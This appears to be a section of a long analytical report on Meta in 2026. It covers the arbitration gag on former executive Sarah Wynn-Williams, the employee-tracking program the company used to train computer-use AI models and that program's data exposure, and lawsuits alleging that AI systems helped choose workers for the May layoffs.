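Sarah Wynn-Williams's case shows what Meta can do when a former employee has signed a broader promise. Facebook, as Meta was then called, dismissed her as director of global public policy on 24 August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement. Wynn-Williams (2026), in *Complaint*, quotes its ban on "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. The agreement allowed good-faith opinions in her later work if they were not disparaging and did not rely on confidential information. In return, Facebook promised not to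 issue disparaging statements about her. The agreement also sent disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

A non-disparagement agreement is far more useful to an employer than a confidentiality agreement, because the employer can enforce it without proving that the information was secret or the statement false. Trade-secret law protects only secrets, and a defamation claim fails if the statement is true.

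Meta seems to have quickly noticed the difference between a defamation claim and a contract claim. On 6 March 2025, days before Wynn-Williams's memoir *Careless People* came out, Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher, Macmillan, about possible defamation. The next day, Meta instead began an emergency arbitration under her severance agreement. Wynn-Williams says that, as of June 2026, Meta had never filed a defamation claim.

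The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March 2025, the day of US publication. Macmillan attended and argued that the agreement did not bind it. Wynn-Williams did not attend. She alleges that Meta sent notice of the hearing only to a defunct email address from its old employment records, then sent the resulting order to her current one. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Gowen found Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief.

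Gowen's order of 12 March barred her from disparaging Meta or promoting the book, "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". It also required her to retract earlier comments where she could. He decided he had no power over Macmillan, which had not signed the agreement, and the book became a number one New York Times bestseller. Similarly, a contract with the person who leaked the July recording would not have bound the group that released it, since that group had presumably promised Meta nothing.

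Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to lift the order, and he refused on 31 March. She alleges that he also suggested she could not hold informal discussions with legislators, because they might repeat the book's claims in public. On 9 April she testified to a Senate subcommittee. Meta would not tell a reporter whether it would seek penalties for the testimony. The two sides then paused the arbitration for mediation. A second arbitrator, who is handling the main case, has since declined to lift or clarify the order.

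Wynn-Williams was due to appear at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, in 2026. On 30 May, her lawyers wrote to the organizers about the order in a letter published by The Nerve. She sat through the panel without speaking. In *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Wynn-Williams alleges that on 12 June Meta still cited this appearance in seeking financial penalties. By her account, Meta counts drawing attention to herself as promoting the book. Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), a press release from her lawyers, adds that Meta asked the arbitrator to make her disclose future public appearances.

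### The money Meta is seeking

Meta wants $50,000 for each breach, according to ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026), which takes the figure from her lawsuit. The non-disparagement clause she quotes doesn't mention that sum. If another part of the agreement does, it looks like a liquidated-damages clause, and an arbitrator applying California law would have to decide whether $50,000 was a reasonable estimate in 2017 of the harm from one critical comment.

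A much larger total of $111 million has also circulated. Doctorow (2026), in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, gives that figure in the summary at the top of his post but "over $11,000,000" in the text, so one of them is probably a typo. At $50,000 per breach, $111 million would mean 2,220 breaches and $11 million 220.

The smaller figure of 220 breaches is easier to believe than 2,220. She sued on 25 June 2026, 469 days after a process server delivered the order to her home on 13 March 2025. To reach 2,220, she would have had to breach the agreement almost five times a day, during a period when she says she never spoke about Meta at a public appearance. Meta could reach 220 by counting critical passages in the book. But it could also reach 2,220, or any number it liked, by counting copies sold, so we can't tell from this arithmetic which figure is right.

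Doctorow also writes that the arbitrator "awarded" Meta the money, which appears to be wrong. Wynn-Williams says Meta is seeking the $50,000, and she alleges that the 2025 order contains no finding that anything in the book was disparaging. Her complaint refers to "untold millions" without giving a total. The $111 million demand is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Her lawsuit and Meta's reply

On 25 June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to cancel the order, halt the arbitration and declare the severance agreement unenforceable. She says she signed it under duress, while still dealing with complications from childbirth. By her account, she had to sign to keep her family's health coverage and to claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses, some of it for Zuckerberg's hotel rooms. She alleges that Meta then paid only $18,369.72 of those expenses.

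Meta told the Associated Press that she was using the legal process "to sell books", that she had accepted a large severance payment, and that the book was "riddled with false claims". Meta said in court that the payment was $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The payment is Meta's best evidence against the claim of duress, though a large payment doesn't rule out pressure. When Meta dismissed her, she also lost 13,167 unvested shares, which she values at about $8 million today.

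She argues that the order is unconstitutional because it is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has decided whether the speech is lawful. US courts almost never allow these. But the First Amendment restricts the government, and Meta is a company enforcing a private contract. People can also sign away some of their right to speak. Her lawyers respond that nobody has yet decided whether she validly did so, and that the order goes beyond the agreement. For instance, the agreement covers particular comments, while the order bans "promoting" an entire book without defining the word.

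She may also have sued too late. The Federal Arbitration Act gives a party three months to ask a court to set aside an award, and she sued more than fifteen months after this one. Her lawyers could argue that an interim order does not start the three-month period, or that the order still restrains her every day.

She also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration they had agreed to in advance. Her book describes alleged harassment by Joel Kaplan, then her supervisor, whom Meta cleared in 2017. Meta is arbitrating a claim that she broke a contract, so she has to persuade the court that this claim is closely enough related to a harassment claim. She must also show that the agreement came before the "dispute", even though it was signed after the alleged harassment. Her lawyers date the dispute to her later disclosures.

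Meta's past statements help her less than her lawyers suggest. In 2018 the company announced it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. In 2022 its board told shareholders that it did not require staff to sign "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them discussing workplace conduct. Her lawyers treat this as a promise never to enforce such clauses, but the passage they quote covers what Meta asks people to sign and does not mention severance agreements that former employees had already signed. She can fairly say that the spirit of the statement differed from its wording.

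California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022, bars severance terms that stop people from disclosing unlawful workplace acts. She signed five years earlier, so the court may have to decide how far the act helps her. Labor law may also help. Her lawyers cite a July 2024 NLRB decision that, by their account, struck down a less restrictive clause in a Meta separation agreement. That law doesn't cover supervisors, and a director would normally count as one. This probably explains why her complaint repeatedly states that she could not hire people or approve budgets using her "own independent judgment", since the legal definition of a supervisor depends on those words.

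Both sides argued before a federal judge on a Thursday in August 2026, apparently the 20th. No ruling on her request is known as of early December. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a recent essay in which she still describes living under the order: "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself."

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee that heard her testimony, took up her case on 16 July 2026, the same day that IBTimes UK reported Bosworth's remark. He wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had never obtained a judgment that anything she said was false, and that "the process is the punishment". The first point is accurate as far as anyone has shown. But Meta's contract claim does not depend on her statements being false, so the point is a better argument for changing the law than for ignoring the agreement.

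Senator Josh Hawley's letter, published in full in his office's *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), asked Meta for its legal bills in the Wynn-Williams arbitration, the calculation behind its financial demand, and any records of monitoring her or her family. It also asked for the name of every current or former employee whom Meta had sued or taken to arbitration since 2016 over a non-disparagement or confidentiality clause, and set a deadline of 14 August. A full answer would show whether Meta has brought similar cases against people other than Wynn-Williams.

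### When the employee sues Meta

An employee who believes Meta has punished them for reporting wrongdoing can bring their own claim. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in 2025, alleging that it retaliated against him for reporting security failures. Federal law protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of suspected fraud, but the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, which is hard to show if the manager responsible had never heard of the report.

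By the autumn of 2026, Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint. Meta asked the judge to dismiss it permanently, arguing that it still did not show that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta also says the judge had already rejected some of the theories Baig repeated.

An employee might secretly report Meta to a regulator in March and lose their job in May. If the manager who chose them for dismissal didn't know about the report, the timing alone would prove little. The employee would have a better case if a colleague who did know had influenced the decision. Anonymity therefore makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. DeFriez and Sevedge, the two researchers who used pseudonyms, would face the same difficulty.

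In August 2026, just before a trial brought by state attorneys general, Meta asked a federal judge for sanctions that would have barred a whistleblower from testifying. The judge refused and called the request an "obvious" attempt "to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

Meta's claim against a leaker might go to arbitration instead of court, depending on what the employee has signed. When laid-off workers sued Meta over the 2026 job cuts, the judge thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, according to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026).

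### Suits against leakers in practice

Other technology companies have sued employees for talking to the press. In 2024 Apple sued Andrew Aude, a former software engineer, accusing him of giving reporters details of unreleased products, including its Journal app and Vision Pro headset. Apple said it had found many of his messages to journalists on his work phone. It dropped the case in early 2025, around the time he published an apology. Apple may have wanted the apology more than damages, since other employees could read it.

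Tesla's case against Martin Tripp went further. Tripp, a technician at its battery factory in Nevada, gave a reporter internal data about waste and damaged battery cells, and described himself as a whistleblower. Tesla sued him in 2018 and eventually claimed losses of $167 million. In 2020 he agreed to pay $400,000, which was about 0.24% of that but still more than most factory workers could afford.

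Both companies had a named employee, a trail of messages or files, and information about products or production, none of which Meta would have in a case over the July recording. Meta itself sued in similar circumstances in 2024, accusing Dipinder Singh Khurana, a former vice president, of copying confidential documents about its data centers and suppliers before leaving for a startup. A rival could use such documents, so Meta had a far more ordinary kind of loss to claim.

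It is unclear whether Meta has sued any leaker since Bosworth's remark. A court case would normally leave a public record, but an arbitration might not. The public learned of the arbitration order against Wynn-Williams largely because Meta posted it on its website.

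## How Meta recorded employees' computer use to train AI

Several of the leaks from Meta in 2026 concerned the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a program that recorded how the company's US employees used their computers in order to train AI models to use computers too. Meta announced it to staff on 21 April and paused it on 22 June, after some of the data became readable across the company. Most of what outsiders know about MCI comes from memos, screenshots and audio that employees leaked.

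### What the software captured

Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026) reproduces the Reuters article that revealed the program the day it was announced. A research scientist had described the tool in a channel for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's models. It would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work-related apps and websites, and occasionally capture the screen for context. Meta wanted the data to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its models still struggled with simple operations such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut.

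The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI* names four of the approved applications: Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VS Code and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant. On 29 May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that the full list covered more than 200 apps and websites, and Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold confirmed the approximate number.

Because Gmail was on the list, the tool could record private messages as well as work. When employees raised this, Bosworth replied that it "may be best not to check personal email on your work computer", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

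One employee used Anthropic's AI model Claude to analyze the tool's log files. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web page addresses, when a computer slept and woke, and anything the user copied and pasted. By her account, MCI stored this information without encryption. Other employees repeated the analysis and found the same. Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about her claims. Two employees told Paul and Sterling that her post later disappeared.

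Log files are good evidence of what the software collected but weaker evidence of what Meta kept, since Meta could have filtered the data afterwards. The lack of encryption would matter whether or not Meta filtered the data. *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports an allegation that the unencrypted data included tax and medical information.

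Employees also complained that MCI had used up a month's home internet allowance within days. Keystrokes and clicks can't explain that. If someone makes 50,000 a day and each takes 100 bytes to record, the total is 5 megabytes, about the size of one large photo. Screenshots are bigger. Suppose each takes one megabyte and the employee has a fairly small allowance of 50 gigabytes. To use it up in five eight-hour days, the tool would have to send a screenshot about every three seconds, which is much more often than "occasional" suggests.

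If the complaints were accurate, either MCI was collecting much more than the launch memo suggested or a fault made it send far more data than necessary. Arnold would not say how much data the tool collected. Neowin reported that in June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, promised "several optimizations" after complaints about data use and battery life, a response that fits either explanation.

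### Why Meta left out staff in Europe

Arnold said Meta installed MCI only on US employees' devices. The company has not publicly explained why, but Platformer attributes the restriction to European privacy laws and worker protections, which it says rule out such invasive tracking.

That is probably the reason, though European law does not ban all monitoring at work. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an employer needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent rarely qualifies, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Bosworth had also told staff they could not opt out on a work laptop. Meta would more likely have had to argue that its interest in training models outweighed its employees' privacy.

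That would be hard to argue for software that records keystrokes and screens. In December 2024 France's data protection authority fined a real estate company €40,000 for monitoring employees excessively with software that measured inactivity and took regular screenshots. In Germany, where staff can elect a works council to represent them, an employer with such a council also needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

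US employers face fewer obstacles. New York, for example, makes them give notice of electronic monitoring but does not let employees refuse it.

The European exemption was also incomplete. Meta acknowledged in a question-and-answer document for staff that if a US employee had MCI on while emailing or chatting with someone abroad, the tool would capture the exchange. Messages from exempt employees in Europe could therefore still be recorded on a US colleague's laptop.

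Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that even this indirect collection could break the GDPR. She argued that staff had written the messages to do their jobs, and that feeding them to an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that the tool's "primary purpose" did not include collecting EU employees' data or recording what was on screens. That defense is weak because the GDPR can apply to data a company collects incidentally. When Tech Policy Press asked the European Commission whether existing law could deal with this kind of data collection, a spokesperson pointed to the GDPR. The Irish regulator is not known to have made any public finding against MCI.

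### How a recording trains a model

A developer can use such recordings for imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict what a person would do next. Software first has to turn each recording into pairs of a screen state and the action that followed it. For example, if an employee marked a software fault as fixed, one pair could be the screen showing the open fault and the click that marked it fixed.

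| Step | What the screen shows | What the employee does next |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | A fault report with the status "Open" | Clicks the status menu |
| 2 | A menu with "Open", "In progress" and "Fixed" | Clicks "Fixed" |
| 3 | An empty comment box | Types "Solved in today's update" |
| 4 | The same box with the comment in it | Presses Control and Enter to save |

During training, the model receives the screen from one row and assigns a probability to each action it could take. The training process then adjusts it to make the employee's actual choice more likely. Developers usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the model gives "Fixed" a 20% chance at step 2, the error is about 1.61. If it later gives "Fixed" 80%, the error falls to 0.22. Over millions of pairs, the model learns which actions tend to follow which screens.

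The four rows do not include the employee's goal. Without it, the model may learn that people often click "Fixed" but not when they should. A person or another model has to add a description such as "mark this fault as fixed", or work out the goal from earlier emails and chats. The need for those messages gives a developer a reason to record many applications at once.

Small errors also add up. A model that chooses correctly 99% of the time at each step, with no chance to recover, would finish a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. One wrong click can also take it to a screen that rarely appears in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Recordings of ordinary work are more useful for this than polished demonstrations because they show people clicking the wrong thing and then fixing it.

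In a memo the day before the MCI announcement, Bosworth wrote that agents would eventually "primarily do the work", with employees supervising and correcting them. He wanted "a closed loop" in which the agents could see where people had felt the need to intervene. Such corrections are especially useful for training because they come from situations where the agent goes wrong.

Developers trained language models on the enormous amounts of text people have published, but few people have published recordings of their work on a computer. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, said in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data" readily available. He was then running Scale AI, a company that collects training data from contractors. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025, according to Platformer.

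### Zuckerberg's explanation

Zuckerberg explained the program to staff at an all-hands meeting on 30 April 2026, and More Perfect Union later obtained a recording of the meeting. He said that AI models learn from watching "really smart people" work. Other developers rely on contractors to demonstrate tasks, and he argued that the average intelligence of Meta's staff was "significantly higher" than that of people available through contracting firms. The News International reports that he expected the recordings of employees' computer use to improve the coding ability of Meta's models faster than competitors could match.

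Zuckerberg described a more ambitious purpose than the one Meta gave publicly. Andy Stone, another Meta spokesperson, had talked about mouse movements, buttons and dropdown menus, which a contractor can demonstrate as well as a senior engineer. An engineer's skill matters when the model has to learn which file to change or how to find a fault. The employee who analyzed the log files had suspected a purpose closer to the one Zuckerberg described. She wrote that the data could support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job", including which dropdown to click and what to do next.

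His argument is plausible for difficult work, but he gave no evidence that employees' recordings produced better models than contractors'. Contractors can also demonstrate a chosen task many times with a clear description of the goal, while an employee's recording includes interruptions, half-finished work and personal messages. Any advantage might not last, since other AI companies could record their own skilled engineers.

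Zuckerberg also told the meeting that it was "not strategically in your interest" for Meta to explain the program in its usual detail, presumably because he expected competitors to hear whatever he said. Employees had to judge the privacy risks from that limited explanation.

### What Meta promised about the data

Stone said in April that Meta would not use MCI data for performance assessments or anything else besides training models. No public evidence shows that it did, but outsiders can't rule it out without a record of who searched the data and why, which Meta has not released. Some workers have since claimed that monitoring influenced the layoffs, which began a month after Meta announced MCI.

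Zuckerberg told staff that the content contained no identifying information and that no human reviewer watched it. Meta told employees that it would separate the data from information identifying them, so it would not be able to look up or delete one person's records.

Removing a name from a file does not make its content anonymous. An email may end with a signature, and a chat about someone's visa application can identify them to anyone on their team. The more of this content Meta removed, the less useful the recordings would be, because each training example pairs what was on the screen with what the employee did. A model can learn without the sender's surname, but it needs to see the email, what the sender wants and which buttons are available. Arnold told Paul and Sterling that the tool focused on how people interact with computers and not on what was on their screens, but the two are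 difficult to separate in imitation learning.

The GDPR generally lets people see and delete their data, except when a company can show it can no longer identify them. California gives employees similar rights, and its privacy law does not cover properly de-identified data. Under both laws, being unable to find one person's records could excuse Meta from deleting them, but only if the data really was that hard to link to a person. A regulator could test this by trying to identify people in a sample of the data, but no such test is publicly known.

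Bosworth also told staff that MCI had completed a privacy review. When someone asked what kind, he replied, "the usual kind?" The employees' petition against the program, which the Hacker News user zeroonetwothree posted as *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, says that staff asked for the reviews and received no completed ones. It specifically mentions the "people data reviews" that Meta requires before anyone processes employee data. Both accounts can be true if Meta finished a review but did not share it, which would have left employees with only Bosworth's word for what the reviewers had considered.

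He had also promised that the data would be "tightly controlled". In June, Kasriel wrote that his team remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch". By 22 June, Meta was investigating why so many of its employees could read the data.

### The exposure of June 2026

Rollet and Dixit (2026), in *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes*, reported the failure for Business Insider that day, using screenshots from inside the company. Data from MCI, including private conversations, performance data and transcriptions, had become accessible to all of Meta's employees. Landymore, in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*, adds that an internal security notice also listed the full text of employees' AI prompts among the exposed data. A Meta engineer discovered the problem, according to Business Standard's *Meta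 tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

The performance data shows how sensitive the recorded material was. If a manager wrote a review in a recorded application, the review could have become readable even if the employee being reviewed had been careful with their own laptop. But the data does not show that Meta broke its promise about performance assessments, because the tool could have recorded a review without anyone meaning to use it.

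Meta rated the incident SEV 2, the third most serious of six levels. "SEV" is engineers' shorthand for severity, and Meta's scale runs from 0, the worst, to 5, the mildest. Business Insider initially misstated the scale and corrected its article the same day.

A Meta spokesperson said the company had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and that it was pausing the program while it investigated. One angry employee agreed that there was no sign of malicious access but complained that Meta had not locked down the data "as originally promised". Meta might be able to tell who opened the files from its access logs, the same kind of record that can help it trace leakers. It has not published what it found, how many people's data was exposed, or for how long.

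*Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) and Quartz (2026) linked the pause to the exposure. The pause may not have taken effect everywhere at once, since Fadilpašić reported that some employees could still see the tool running afterwards. A program can run on a laptop without sending anything, so this does not prove that Meta was still collecting data.

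### Bosworth's account

Bosworth gave his fullest explanation in the interview with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, filmed in late June and released in July. EconDash's *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes* reproduces part of Business Insider's report on the interview. Bosworth said the data had been "quite secure" and only a small number of people could reach it, but a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put it "in a place it wasn't supposed to go". Meta did not suspect foul play, and Bosworth said there had been "no breach".

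Bosworth's explanation that a researcher made an honest mistake is plausible. Researchers regularly copy data to process it or run an experiment, and a folder with the wrong permissions can expose a copy even when the original is secure. But nobody outside Meta has confirmed his account, and he gave it within about a week of the pause, while the company was still investigating. Even if he is right, Meta had built a system in which one person's mistake could let the whole company read colleagues' private conversations.

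Bosworth also said that the data was in a transformed state when it reached the wrong place, meaning that Meta had already processed it, though he did not say how. If the private conversations in the security notice came from this processed copy, the processing had not removed them. That would be strong evidence against Zuckerberg's assurance that the content contained no identifying information. Alternatively, Meta may have intended to remove such material at a later stage, in which case the researchers working before that stage could see it.

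Bosworth seems to have used "no breach" to mean that nobody had broken in from outside. Under the GDPR, a breach also includes accidental disclosure to people not authorized to see the data. If the exposed files included messages from European staff and the GDPR applied to them, Meta would have had 72 hours to notify a regulator, unless it judged the exposure unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It is not publicly known whether Meta notified one.

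In the same interview, Bosworth said that MCI had been collecting too much of the same thing. "Variance is far more important than a high volume," he told Thompson, because near-identical examples count as one. This makes technical sense because a model learns very little from the ten-thousandth recording of someone opening Gmail, but may learn a lot from the first recording of someone using an unfamiliar accounting tool.

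The Next Web reports that he gave this as the reason Meta had let more people opt out, but it is only a partial explanation. Opting out makes the data more varied only if the people who leave do much the same work as those who stay, and Meta let people decide for themselves whether to leave. If the company had only wanted less repetition, it could have discarded duplicates or recorded fewer people in common jobs.

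Bosworth's dates are also doubtful. He said the wider opt-outs came "a couple of weeks" after launch and allowed an "infinite pause". Business Standard reports that in June, at least five weeks after the announcement, Meta began letting employees pause the tool for up to 30 minutes at a time. Bosworth may have been thinking of a later change, or counting from a launch that came after the announcement.

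### The program since the pause

Meta has suspended MCI but not permanently canceled it, according to the latest available report, a 15 September Business Standard article based on Business Insider's reporting. The company indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. No restart or cancellation is publicly known as of early December 2026.

An optional program would yield less data, and probably a different mix of it. People who handle confidential material might be the first to decline, so the recordings would contain fewer examples of legal, medical or personnel work. Meta could pay volunteers or record staged tasks on separate computers, which would also protect private messages. But that would bring the company closer to the contractor model that Zuckerberg had wanted to improve on.

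Meta has not explained how it used the recordings from the two months that MCI ran, or whether it trained any model on them. It has not announced that it deleted them. Its inability to find one person's records would not prevent it from deleting the entire collection.

If Meta did train a model on the recordings, deleting them would not remove what the model had learned, but a regulator can order a company to delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos, after accusing it of misleading those users. Meta's employees are in a different legal position from an app's customers, and no regulator is known to have made a similar demand over MCI.

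## How the 2026 layoffs were made and what part AI played

Two days after Meta told employees about the tracking software, it told them it would cut about a tenth of their jobs. Calling the cuts "AI-driven" could mean that Meta wanted the money for AI, that AI could now do the work, or that AI chose who would go. Meta has come close to admitting that it wanted the money, has hinted that AI would do some of the work, and denies under oath that AI chose anyone.

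### From the April memo to the May notices

On 23 April 2026 Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told staff in a memo that the company would lay off 10% of them on 20 May. She wrote earlier than planned. AdNews' *Meta cuts 10% of staff* quotes her: "since this has leaked, I want to share what I can right now". Employees waited almost four weeks to learn who would lose their jobs. According to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 open roles.

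Gale sent another memo on 18 May, two days before the layoffs. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported that Meta was moving 7,000 people into AI-related jobs. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026), a Reuters article, puts Meta's headcount at 77,986 at the end of March.

| What Meta did | Number | Share of March headcount |
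|---|---:|---:|
| Laid people off | about 8,000 | 10.3% |
| Moved people to AI work | about 7,000 | 9.0% |
| Closed unfilled openings | 6,000 | none, since nobody held these jobs |

The layoffs and transfers add up to 19.2% of the workforce, close to the 20% Gale gave in her memo.

Some employees were notified by email at 4 a.m., and engineering and product teams accounted for the largest share of the cuts, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. Laid-off employees in the United States remained employed for a period after the notices. The 26 employees who later sued had separation dates starting on 22 July, 63 days after the notices. Federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff.

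Meta had also said it would make more cuts later, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Used AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions for Layoffs* (2026). The 8,000 figure therefore covers the round that began in May and may not be the total for the year.

### Applied AI

Meta formed its Applied AI division in March 2026 with about 6,500 engineers and product managers. That division and the Agent Transformation Accelerator were two of the four groups that received people in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026). Bosworth, the technology chief who wanted to sue leakers, had announced both groups before Gale's memo, so he had also helped design the reorganization that many of the leakers were unhappy about.

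Some employees had already moved by the time Gale wrote. Others would find out on 20 May, the day colleagues received layoff notices. Staff said Meta had "drafted" them, which suggests they felt they had little choice, though it is unclear whether anyone could refuse. Meta has not published how it divided the 7,000 among the four groups. Many of them are probably also in the figure of 6,500 for Applied AI, so adding the two numbers would count those people twice.

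In the May memo, quoted in HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*, Gale said that many managers had used "AI native design principles" to plan the new structure. She said many organizations could now work with fewer layers of management and smaller teams, which she called "pods/cohorts". She did not explain the principles. They could mean that a team of five with AI tools can do what ten people did before, or only that Meta wanted fewer managers.

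### Cutting pay to fund AI

The best evidence that Meta cut jobs to help pay for AI is Gale's April memo. She wrote that the company wanted to run more efficiently and to "offset the other investments we're making". As Fortune (2026) noted, the phrase only alludes to AI, but Meta had no other investment of comparable size. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) also interpreted the phrase as a reference to Meta's heavy spending on AI.

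Layoffs could cover only a small part of that spending. Meta expected capital expenditure of between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, mostly for data centers and the equipment in them. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost the company $400,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, cutting them would save $3.2 billion a year, enough for eight or nine days of capital spending. Over six years the saving would reach $19.2 billion, about 14% of one year's capital budget at the $135 billion midpoint of Meta's range. Severance pay would reduce the saving in the first year, and closing 6,000 vacancies saves only money that Meta had planned to spend.

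"Offset" is therefore an accurate word for what the layoffs did, provided it isn't taken to mean that they paid for the data centers. Meta could have kept the 8,000 employees and accepted a lower profit. The employees who sued point out that the company had record revenue, according to FindLaw.

### Replacing people with AI

Meta intended AI to take over some of its employees' work. Fox Business' *Meta shifts 7,000 workers into AI roles as layoffs, manager cuts loom* cites Reuters in reporting that the company increasingly wanted AI agents to do tasks that staff handled. Zuckerberg had said early in 2026 that AI would begin to change work dramatically that year. Bosworth's April memo about agents also suggests that Meta had this intention.

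An employer can cut jobs because AI already does the work or because the employer expects it to soon. If that expectation is wrong, the remaining employees have to do the work, or it doesn't get done.

A recording from 2 July suggests that Meta based the layoffs at least partly on the progress it expected from AI. Zuckerberg told a company meeting in California that Meta's AI push "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months, according to IBTimes UK's *The $145 Billion Lie* (2026). Those four months began in early March, when Meta was forming Applied AI, about seven weeks before Gale announced the layoffs. AI was therefore progressing more slowly than Zuckerberg had expected throughout the period in which Meta announced and carried out the cuts.

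He may not have known that in April, and AI could have disappointed him and still saved enough time to cover the layoffs. If Meta had expected AI to save 30% of employees' time and it saved 15%, Zuckerberg could fairly complain, but the saving would more than cover a 10% cut. It would not also cover the people Meta moved to new groups. After the layoffs and the moves, about 63,000 of the original 78,000 employees were left to do the company's existing work. For them to do all of it in the same hours, AI would have had to save about 19% of everyone's time. Meta could have dropped some projects instead, and some of the people who moved probably took their old work with them.

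The quotation is also short, and the outlet, not Zuckerberg, supplied the words "AI push". He could have meant the quality of Meta's models, how quickly its agents were improving, or how well the new teams were working. Only slow progress with the agents, or with staff's use of them, would be direct evidence against the idea that AI had replaced the people who left. Whichever he meant, a forecast can be wrong without being dishonest, so the headline's "lie" goes too far.

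The mix of jobs cut does not show whether the layoffs were meant to replace people with AI or only to save money. A company might start with engineers for either reason, because AI is especially useful for programming and engineers are expensive.

Gary Tay, one of the engineers laid off, had spent much of the past year building AI systems that he said sped up workloads by 200–300%. IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs* quotes his LinkedIn post, in which he wrote that he had been "training up my new pod engineer" the day before. His account partly fits the idea that AI replaced workers, since a team that works three times as fast may need fewer people. It also suggests that a person, helped by AI, would do at least some of his work after he left.

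On this evidence, one of Meta's aims was to replace workers with AI, but there is little to show that AI was already doing the work of 8,000 people in May. Meta could show this by publishing which tasks its AI agents had taken over. If it hired many people for the same jobs, that would suggest AI had not been doing the work.

### The 26 employees and what they allege

The claim that AI chose whom to dismiss comes mainly from a lawsuit that 26 current and former employees filed on 13 July 2026. They sued anonymously, as Does 1 to 26, and live in six states and Washington, D.C. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, the case, set out in a 71-page complaint, appears to be the first of its kind against a major US technology company. The employees bring 21 claims under federal and state law, according to Sellers (2026) in *Judge won't block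 Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*.

All 26 say that Meta selected them for layoff within two years after they took or requested protected leave or asked for a disability adjustment at work. Ortutay and Olson report that eight are women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four are men who had taken parental leave. One woman had taken leave to care for a relative. Others had taken medical leave, including a man who says his manager warned him that taking it would get him laid off.

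HR Dive describes several more of the plaintiffs. A scientist was on pregnancy leave, before the birth, when Meta selected her for dismissal. A manager says Meta demoted him after one medical leave and chose him for dismissal weeks into another. An engineer says he received a lower rating because of "broken time" when an injury kept him from working.

They allege that Meta scored and ranked employees using "a constellation of internal artificial-intelligence systems", including Metamate, its AI assistant. Linh Doan, a human resources director at Meta, filed a sworn declaration on 23 July, and the table lists the other main systems alongside her denials. CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* reports her declaration in detail.

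| Alleged system | Data it allegedly used | Doan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity score | Keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browsing, messages and email | HR and business leaders could not access the tracking program's data |
| AI-usage dashboards | How many tokens each employee used | Token use was not a criterion |
| "Second brain" agents | Employees' own messages and documents | Data used to train the agents was not a criterion |
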